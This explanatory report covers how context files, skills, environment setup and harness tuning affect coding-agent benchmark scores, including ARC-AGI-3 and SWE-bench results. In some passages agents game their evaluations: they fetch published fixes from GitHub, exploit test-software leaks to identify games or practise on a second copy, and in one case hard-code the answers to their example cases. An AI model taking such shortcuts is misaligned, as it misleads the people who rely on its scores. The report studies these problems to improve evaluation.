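*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* reports a similar result for newer models. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 58.8% of tasks without a context file and 56.9% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code solved 53.3% without and 55.6% with. In the near misses, the agents generally had the facts they needed but made engineering mistakes. The study was small and had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

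*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that average completion time and output length fell by about 20% when an AGENTS.md file was present, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. A file can spare an agent some searching, but it can also prompt additional tests, so the net effect probably depends on the repository.

### Skills written by experts and by models

Skills have produced larger gains than instruction files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the 16 software engineering tasks, it rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. Natural science had the largest gain, at 28.8 percentage points. Skills probably helped more because they described specialised procedures that the models lacked, while much of what an instruction file contains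 is already visible in the code.

The 16.6-point average gain is probably higher than most users would see. The skills could not contain answers to particular tasks, but reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, and someone had matched the skills to each task in advance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested 84 of the tasks and found that performance dropped substantially when the agent had to choose which skills to load and irrelevant skills were mixed in with the right ones. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) paired public skills with real repositories and found effects ranging from a gain of 17.7 points to a loss of 17.0. Agents using the harmful skills followed a template against the task's instructions.

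In *SkillsBench*, three agents that wrote their own skills before attempting each task had pass rates 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without any skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, and some followed confidently worded but wrong advice in them. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

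### Tools for Meta's private code

A better harness can make written preparation unnecessary. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Harvest from 132 requests that Meta's developers had typed into an AI assistant. The tasks use the company's private code, much of it in Hack, a language Meta developed. A harness with code navigation, error diagnostics and a search of internal knowledge consistently did better than one with basic search and about a third as many tools. With Claude Opus 4.6, file searches fell from 31.4% of tool calls in the basic harness to 13.4% in the richer one.

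Instruction files written by Meta's developers raised the basic harness's pass rate by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks, but made runs 32% slower. They pointed the agent to specialised tools, such as ones that run only the relevant tests. The same files did not help in the richer harness and sometimes did slight harm, apparently because its tools already supplied the information. This may also help explain why the files did so little for Claude Code and Codex, which come with capable tools.

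*How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, a summary of *REAP* in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, says that the richer harness raised pass rates more than a change of model did. *REAP* itself does not make that comparison. Its five models scored between 42.9% and 58.2%, with the top three within about a point of each other. A modest gain from the harness would exceed the difference among those three, but it would have to be more than 15 points to exceed the gap between the weakest model and the strongest.

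Harvest may favour agents in general, because every task comes from a session that ended with developers approving and merging the code. Requests the assistant couldn't complete are probably underrepresented.

### Installing an unfamiliar repository

Without a container, an agent must find the right versions of the language and libraries, start any databases and work out whether the result runs. This was very hard for agents in early 2025. The best method in *EnvBench* (2025) configured 6.69% of 329 Python repositories and 29.47% of 665 repositories in Java and related languages.

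Later systems do much better, although the tests differ. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that divides installation into stages and returns to an earlier working stage after a failure, using 54 repositories from the SetupBench benchmark. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) assembled 200 Python repositories, favouring those that an agent could not configure within ten steps. Its system, Graph2Env, keeps a map of everything the repository needs. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the software behind 51 research papers and a machine with none of the required programs installed.

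| Test | Agent and model | Condition for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | A check command succeeds | 68.5% to 75.9% per attempt |
| 200 Python repositories | Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The tests load | 71.5% |
| 200 Python repositories | Graph2Env, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The tests load | 81.0% |
| DeployBench | OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex | An experiment from the paper runs | 51.0% |

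HerAgent reports a higher main result, 90.7%, because it counts a repository as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. All three attempts succeeded on only 25 of the 54 repositories. Loading the tests is also an easier standard than passing them. Among the 200 Python repositories, an average of 50.3% of tests passed with Claude Code and 59.3% with Graph2Env. In DeployBench, 102 of the 181 failures occurred because the agent stopped too early, often after checking something easier than the experiment it had to run. The best models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better.

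At these failure rates, an agent that must install repositories itself can score much lower than it would in a ready-made container. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks in such a container but can install only 72% of repositories by itself. If it solves nothing without a working installation, its overall pass rate falls to about 58%. The drop would be smaller if it could write some correct code without running it.

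Pan and colleagues also tested partial preparation by giving Graph2Env's initial map and installation script to another agent, SWE-agent. The share of repositories it set up rose from 50% to 62%. In *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents saved a tested set of installation and checking commands for later sessions. Producing this set took a median of 24.6 minutes per repository. On three benchmarks, it reduced a later agent's median setup time from 285 to 112 seconds, 338 to 282 and 392 to 310. At those rates, the time saved exceeds the preparation time after roughly 9 to 27 later sessions.

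### Fair preparation and what to disclose

A working container takes little effort to set up, and most companies already have some way to install their own software. Starting a demonstration from a working container therefore gives the agent little unfair advantage if its intended users would start from one too. But such a demonstration is a poor guide to how the agent would handle abandoned research code or a repository that nobody at the company knows how to run.

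Expert knowledge is harder to obtain. Instruction files and skills written by models did not raise pass rates, but automatically produced installation scripts helped. One plausible reason is that running a script shows whether it works, while written advice can be wrong without causing an error. A company can therefore automate much of the installation but may still need people who know the code to write the guidance. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, suggests sharing such guidance across an organisation through templates, but cautions that a harness can capture only part of a developer's experience.

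OpenAI's repository is fair evidence of what Codex can do after months of work by engineers who understand it well. It would be a misleading forecast for a customer who plans to install Codex in an old codebase and add a short instruction file. Vendors can show how much the preparation matters by rerunning the same tasks and removing one part of it at a time. They could delete the instruction file, then switch off the custom search tools, then start from a bare machine. They should also report how many attempts each task received, whether the agent had written the repository itself, and how much work goes into maintaining the documents and checks. Lopopolo describes OpenAI's files and tools in detail but gives no such comparison and no separate figure for the hours spent on preparation.

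## Harnesses built around the test tasks

Documents and scripts add knowledge of a setting to the environment. Developers can also build that knowledge into the harness, and the agent carries it into every new setting, whether or not it is useful there.

### How task knowledge enters a harness

A developer typically runs the agent on a set of tasks, reads the records of failed attempts and changes something in the harness, such as a line in the prompt, a tool or a check that runs before the agent finishes. The developer then reruns the tasks and keeps the change if the score rises. After dozens of rounds, the harness contains a lot of information about those tasks, even if nobody wrote an answer into it.

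Some of that information is useful for other tasks. If an agent often stops without running its code, an instruction to run it first should help with most programming tasks. But if the agent failed one task because its program could read only one of two file formats, an instruction to support both may fix that task and no other. Each change raises the score by one task, so readers cannot tell from the score which one is general. STeP, the web agent with fixed procedures for WebArena's tasks, relied on narrow changes.

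Keeping the highest-scoring version of a harness also selects partly for luck. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions, and chance causes their measured scores to vary with a standard deviation of about two points. On average, the highest score will be about three points above that version's true level. Rerunning that version on the same tasks would reveal the luck but not any overfitting to those tasks.

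### ARC-AGI-3's public and private games

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to keep this kind of preparation out of its official scores. In each game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, over a series of levels that combine earlier ideas in new ways. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. They must also differ from one another, and the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

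*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half are for a competition. The private games are much harder than the public ones and, by design, use different mechanics.

The foundation separated the sets this sharply because it believes that models had absorbed its earlier benchmarks. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Keeping the test puzzles secret gives little protection if they closely resemble the public ones.

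An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person playing the game for the first time:

level score = (human's actions / agent's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so an agent that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Only actions in the game count, so the agent can reason and run calculations for any length of time without losing points.

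A low score can therefore mean that the agent solved the game slowly. Under the formula, knowing the rules in advance is also an advantage, because the agent can skip the exploration that lowers a newcomer's score. A harness can save actions without that knowledge, for example by having the agent simulate its moves first.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and then tests it on those games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as training on lookalike games or adding strategies that suit the format. It can raise scores on the private games too, without improving the agent at anything else.

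For these reasons, the foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. For that leaderboard, it tests every model with the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. When the benchmark was released, the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### The experiment with three target games

The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. The results varied widely between games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

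The paper concludes that specially engineered harnesses' performance on games their builders had seen does not carry over to unseen games. Its own example contradicts this, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three target games. The builders apparently had not seen either one, yet the harness transferred very well to one (97.1%) and not at all to the other. To support this conclusion, the foundation would need to show that scores were much higher on the three target games than on the other 22, after allowing for difficulty. The paper reports neither average.

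The zero on BP35 may also be due more to the game than to the harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran two newer models on all 25 public games, each with four harness setups. Scores on BP35 stayed between 0.6% and 8.8%, even when the agent could rewrite its harness during the game, while scores on TR87 ranged from 0% to 100%. BP35 is apparently hard for agents in general, whereas success on TR87 depends heavily on the harness.

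Part of the foundation's argument is still useful. A high score on one game, even an unfamiliar one, is a poor predictor of how the same harness will do on another.

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

By the middle of 2026, several harnesses had almost perfect scores on the public set. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares versions of an agent based on Codex. The most elaborate version writes a program that simulates the game, then checks the program against every recorded move. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed all the public levels and scored about 99%, using fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline.

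Much of the result is probably due to the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting, a simpler version that only had to keep written notes also completed every level. In the main experiment, the notes version had scored 34.2% with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and 72.5% with GPT-5.5 at a higher setting.

Rodionov had to close several leaks to get these results. Early versions of the test software exposed enough information for an agent to identify the game, search the web or start a second copy of the game to practise on. The final setup hid the games' names and blocked general internet access. But GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games and may have been trained on them. Rodionov, who did not test held-out games, therefore claims only that agents have saturated the public set.

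Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run with Claude Opus 5 and an open-source toolkit for building agents. The post compares this result with the model's score of 30.16% without the harness and presents the difference as unused intelligence. The 99.95% comes from 25 games, the size of the public set, but the post does not state which games the 30.16% covers. If the lower score is a leaderboard score on the private games, which are harder, the two runs differ in both the harness and the games.

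The post also describes the harness as the same one that developers use in production. The general toolkit may be, but the run included code written for ARC-AGI-3, which turned the board into text, logged every move and carried out queues of actions. This code didn't reveal any game's rules, and the model did much of the remaining work itself, writing 734 scripts across the 25 games.

Wang and colleagues mention another harness, VISTA, with a reported perfect score on the public games, also using Claude Opus 5. Such results show that a strong model with a good harness can finish these games efficiently. But simple replay could achieve the same score, so the score alone does not show how much the agent worked out for itself. It also does not show how the agent would do on harder games with different mechanics.

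The competition offers some evidence from games that entrants cannot see. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three leading entries as of June 30. The third-placed entrant found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, and the entry's best run had most of its extra components switched off. Tufa Labs, which placed first, reported that hand-crafted tools made its model worse. These are developers' impressions rather than controlled comparisons, and the entries ran on fairly small open models, which may respond to tools differently from the strongest models.

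### A small drop on ARC-AGI-2

Tuning on public tasks does not always produce a large home advantage. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver for the previous benchmark, a set of static puzzles. The solver generates up to 29 candidate answers for each puzzle by treating it as text, an image or a programming problem. Three copies of a judging model then read all the reasoning and choose two final answers.

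Land tuned the solver on the 120 public evaluation puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. It scored 72.9% on 120 semi-private puzzles that played no part in its development. This 3.2-point drop is a fairer measure of home advantage than a comparison between ARC-AGI-3's public and private games, because the foundation had calibrated the ARC-AGI-2 sets to be similarly difficult. Overfitting may not account for the whole drop, since privacy settings on the semi-private run prevented the model from testing its code as it wrote it, and many requests to the model failed. But with only 120 puzzles in each set, the drop has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a moderate home advantage is possible.

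The solver's design may explain why so much of its performance carried over. It contains no rules for particular puzzles and its prompts don't prescribe a method of reasoning, but it does include knowledge of the puzzle format. Land tried nine ways of writing a grid as text and found that a poor choice could reduce performance by about 10%. This knowledge remains useful on private puzzles because they have the same format, though the foundation might call it domain-specific overfitting.

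### Letting a program improve the harness

A second AI agent can now do the developer's job of reading failures and changing the harness. Researchers call this automatic harness evolution. It usually works as follows:

1. Start with a simple harness and a set of tuning tasks.
2. Run the agent on every task and record its actions and results.
3. Have a second agent summarise the records and look for causes of failure.
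4. Let that agent edit the harness, then run the tasks again.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the harness with the highest average score.

With n tasks and m attempts at each, the score that decides which harness wins is

R̄(h) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ(h)

where Rᵢⱼ(h) is 1 if harness h solves task i on attempt j and 0 if it fails. Nothing in this formula rewards performance on other tasks. A search can therefore overfit in the same way as a developer, and it can go through many more changes in the same time.

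In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied their method, AHE, to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark. They began with a harness whose only tool ran shell commands. After ten rounds of AHE, which took about 32 hours, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's own Codex harness scored 71.9%.

Each edit in AHE comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix and which it may break, and the next round tests these predictions. About 34% of the predicted fixes occurred, against 6.5% for random guesses. Only 12% of the predicted breakages occurred, against about 6% for random guesses. The editing agent was poor at predicting harm even to tasks whose records it could read, and it would have no record of harm to tasks outside the set.

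### Tests on tasks outside the search

The 77.0% is a score on the same tasks that guided the search. Wang and colleagues criticise this practice. They also point out that harness evolution uses many attempts, so a fair comparison should give an unchanged harness just as many. They ran AHE for five rounds on a corrected version of the benchmark with three models. When the search had access to the test results, the average pass rate on a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Most of the apparent benefit came from repeated attempts, since the search's attempts solved 79.0% of tasks at least once and five runs of the original harness solved 82.0%.

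They then divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the average pass rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. But in their earlier experiment, the single-attempt score rose by only about two points on the tasks used in the search, so there was little gain to lose. The result is equally consistent with a search that found few improvements of any kind. They ran half as many rounds as Lin and colleagues, with one attempt per task instead of at least two, and switched off a component that gathers ideas from outside sources. With 34 test tasks, they could also have missed a real gain of a few points.

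Harness changes helped far more when the agent adapted to one game at a time. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its memory, instructions and tools while it played, with a budget of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5%, compared with 43.3% when it played repeatedly in a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2%, compared with 21.1% in the fixed harness. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and tracking routes. On the game TR87, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8% to 100%.

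The agent in this experiment adapts to an unfamiliar game during the test, using feedback from the game. If a user's agent could adapt to its own tasks in the same way, the user would benefit too, even if none of the tools written for one game worked in the next. Such an agent needs clear feedback and enough attempts, which games provide more readily than most workplaces.

### How much of the gain carries over

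Lin and colleagues tested whether AHE's finished harness would transfer by running it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its pass rate was 75.6%, barely above the starting harness's 75.2%, but it used 12% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The harness also raised the scores of five other model configurations on Terminal-Bench 2 by 2.3 to 10.1 points. Those gains show that its benefit did not depend on one model, but they were measured on the tasks used to develop it.

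In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent overfitting by restricting what the search may change. Their method, HarnessCompass, forbids edits that name a particular task, test or piece of the code being repaired, and rules that respond to keywords found only in certain tasks. Before making an edit, the editing agent must consider whether the edit would help with a software library the agent has never seen. The agent also reports which features of the harness hindered it, and the method merges the best changes from separate searches for tools and for written guidance.

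The harness search ran on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the other 450 held back. The starting harness can serve as the reference solver because nobody had tuned it to either set. The adjusted drop is then the gain on the 50 tuning tasks minus the gain on the 450 held-out tasks.

| Harness and study | Tuning tasks | Other tasks | Gain on tuning tasks | Gain on other tasks | Adjusted drop |
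|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, Lin and colleagues | 89 terminal tasks | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 6.9 points |
| AHE, Zhang and colleagues | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 450 from the same benchmark | 9.0 points | 3.1 points | 5.9 points |
| HarnessCompass, Zhang and colleagues | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 450 from the same benchmark | 12.0 points | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |

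HarnessCompass kept nearly three-quarters of its gain on tasks not used in the search, while AHE kept about a third in the same test. The adjusted drops are imprecise because each of the 50 tasks counts for two points. The two benchmarks in the first row may also leave different amounts of room for improvement.

The ban on task-specific edits seems to account for much of the result. With that rule alone, the pass rate was 62.0% on the tuning tasks and 58.4% on the held-out tasks. Adding the agent's reports raised the tuning score to 66.0% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. Merging the separate searches left the tuning score at 66.0% and raised the held-out score to 60.4%. The last two versions therefore differed by 4.6 points on the held-out tasks, but their tuning scores gave no reason to prefer the better one.

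Even the better version's success is limited evidence that the harness would work in new environments. Zhang and colleagues divided the tasks at random, so both sets come from the same small group of Python projects. The finished harness did help a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising its pass rate on the 450 tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%.

### Agents that build other agents

Users now also ask coding agents to build complete agents for recurring jobs, such as translating scientific papers. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 assignments to test how well this works. In ten of them, the coding agent starts with only a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and see its scores on the examples. The researchers then freeze the new agent and run it on six cases that the coding agent never saw.

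Five models each attempted ten assignments to build an agent. In 11 of the 50 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them had the answers to its two example cases written into its code.

The fall of more than 80 points combines home advantage with other causes of failure. The unseen cases were designed to test parts of the written requirement that the examples omit, so an agent can fail because it lacks a requested feature. Many of the new agents were also unreliable. Across all the building assignments, 58% of the recorded runs on unseen cases failed a basic validity check, usually because the program crashed or ran out of time. A user who asked for an agent that meets the whole requirement, and had watched it succeed only on the examples, would still see the full fall in performance.

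Five other assignments allow a fairer comparison. In these, the coding agent improves an existing agent, and the examples and unseen cases come from the same pool of benchmark tasks. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the unseen cases, so the adjusted drop is 11.3 points with the original agent as the reference solver. Some of this drop is due to luck, because the procedure keeps whichever version scores highest on the examples.

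For PinchBench, one of the five benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a harness with separate instructions for the kinds of task it had seen, and the code chose among them by keyword. The harness gained 59.4 points on the example tasks but lost 15.1 points on unseen ones.

Withholding examples does not solve the problem, because builders need some cases to find basic faults. In a smaller experiment with two building assignments, scores on unseen cases rose by about 30 points when the builder received two examples instead of none. Two more examples brought no further gain. Builders can learn little about the rest of the job from only a few cases.

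### Keeping one agent for every environment

A different approach is to test agents without adapting them to any of the environments. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises one such study, Exgentic by Bandel and colleagues, as a comparison of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the differences in score than the agent design did, although design still mattered.

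Rodionov's own framework, EnvTraverse, connects an agent to the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a set of text-based mazes called AGI Maze, and Terminal-Bench. The agent's code, prompts and general tools stay the same across all three, while each environment supplies a description of the task and the available actions.

Rodionov first tested a single change to the prompt. The original told the agent to work until it had finished, while the new version tells it to stop and report when it is unsure. When the agent stops, an automatic script reminds it of the goal and tells it to continue, without giving any advice about the task. Rodionov developed this change on ARC-AGI-3, where it raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. On AGI Maze, which Rodionov had not used to choose the instruction, it helped in seven of eight comparisons, by up to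 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench the effects were small and mixed. At least some of the improvement therefore carried over to a new environment, though the change raised computing costs on both ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze.

Practice in the environment helped less reliably. Before some of the mazes, the agent played seven tutorial mazes with a visible map. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose slightly in three of the four.

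A harness made for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general one. It organises the agent's records by level and attempt, requires the agent to write notes on how the game works, and controls when a failed level restarts. Rodionov describes these features as ways of using information that the general agent already has, rather than as extra facts about the games.

Rodionov tested how much one of these features matters by adding a single rule to the general agent. The game's description already includes the instruction to restart a level after losing. Under the new rule, a script restarts the level and the agent is not allowed to. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games, with the general agent using the stop-and-report instruction.

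| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With restart rule | Specialised agent | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 34% |

The restart rule recovered between 34% and 60% of the gap. It tripled the computing cost with GPT-5.5 at high effort, so extra computation may explain much of the gain for that model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the cost rose by only about 5%.

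The gap between the general and specialised agents shrank from about 18 points to 7 as the model improved, but the general agent also had less room to improve. The specialised harness removed 28% of the shortfall from a perfect score with GPT-5.5 at high effort and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. The smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself show that strong models will soon need no special harness.

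A restart rule doesn't contain the solution to any particular game, and it should apply equally to the private games. It is useless on Terminal-Bench, which has no levels to restart.

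## Harnesses matched to one model

A harness can also suit one model better than another. A rule that restarts failed levels helps any model, but other features favour a model that is used to them. For example, a model may have practised with particular tools, learned one message format or come to rely on seeing its own earlier reasoning. A harness with those features gives that model a home advantage even on completely new tasks, because the harness is still familiar.

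### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, which are unpublished. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. With this harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

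| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

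The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Across the games it solved at the same reasoning effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

With reasoning switched off (bottom row), the adapter still added 61.5 points. There should be little private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so most of the gain probably came from compaction. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because with reasoning off it worked out its moves in the visible replies, which the harness keeps.

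OpenAI had already run into this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. It could see its past moves and brief notes but none of the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

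OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that uses compaction instead of deletion. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both settings and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official harness differed from the conditions in which the model was trained and is normally used.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that it used a provider adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. The gap between the two harnesses was therefore 29.7 points, down from 37.2 for GPT-6 Astra's best scores. The gap narrowed entirely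 because the Standard score rose, since GPT-6 Astra's adapter score was already close to 100%.

### Comparing scores from different harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's figure was obtained with the Provider Adapter and Sol's with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake.

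In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That 54.9-point improvement is still large, but the other 37.2 points of the reported difference came from running Astra in another harness. Sol would probably have gained from the adapter too, since the same two features nearly tripled its score on the public games.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each labelled with its harness. It keeps the Standard harness to make comparisons fair and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

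A buyer should look at the score whose conditions match the intended product. Codex already retains reasoning and compacts long conversations, and TNW points out that any developer can use these features. If a company's own software passes only visible text from one request to the next, its setup is closer to the Standard harness.

### Better memory or a better match

The adapter's advantage may depend less on the particular model than its name suggests. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) examined the gap between the two harnesses by changing one component at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. In the table, the invitation to take notes is a sentence in the Standard harness's prompt that tells the model to repeat any information to be carried forward.

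| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old messages instead of deleting them closed 86% of the gap, without returning any of the model's private reasoning. Any harness could do this for any model. If the result is typical, much of the difference between ARC Prize's two scores reflects how poorly the Standard harness retains old messages, and a neutral harness with summaries would score much closer to the adapter.

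The returned reasoning is more specific to the provider because it must be in the provider's own format. Adding it raised the average from 36.3 to 71.8, but the size of the gain depends heavily on one run. On the game FT09, the configuration without notes or returned reasoning scored 18.1 in the run that counted and 71.4 in an earlier one. Using the earlier run reduces the gain's share of the gap from 57% to 35%. Two runs of the Standard harness on the same game also differed widely, scoring 58.2 and 18.1. Lencevicius chose the four games partly because the published gap on them was large, so these percentages may not hold for the other 21.

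### Three coding harnesses and the rerun test

On coding tasks, the choice of harness usually makes much less difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and the open-source OpenCode. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line. The other two add file tools, long instructions and automatic compaction, which shortens long conversations.

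Earlier studies had reported differences of more than 20 points between harnesses, mostly from single runs. Some harnesses were also poorly connected to the benchmark. In one study that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han therefore reran each model in at least one unchanged harness and compared the effect of switching harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same one.

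Liu and Han took their main tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted a larger set, of which 445 tasks could be scored. In early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Agents copying the same fixes in all three harnesses could have made the harnesses look equal, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access. Memorised fixes may still have narrowed the differences between harnesses.

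The larger set included twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. In eight of them, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points. On the hard tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with the same harness and model, while switching the model changed 26%.

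Claude Opus 5.5 allows a direct test of home advantage because Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. The model solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 tasks from the larger set, Claude Code led each of the others by about two percentage points, with intervals from roughly 0 to 4. The scores were between 93% and 95%, so there was little room for a bigger lead.

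The other three models can serve as the reference solver. On average, they scored 0.5 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-swe-agent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher. The adjusted home advantage is therefore about 2.5 points. It may be smaller, because the other models reached Claude Code through a translation layer that could have held them back. DeepSeek's own harness gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash no visible advantage. The model solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks there, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three harnesses.

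There were exceptions, and their direction depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply was cut off, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-swe-agent on the hard tasks, but the two harnesses were less than two points apart on the larger set.

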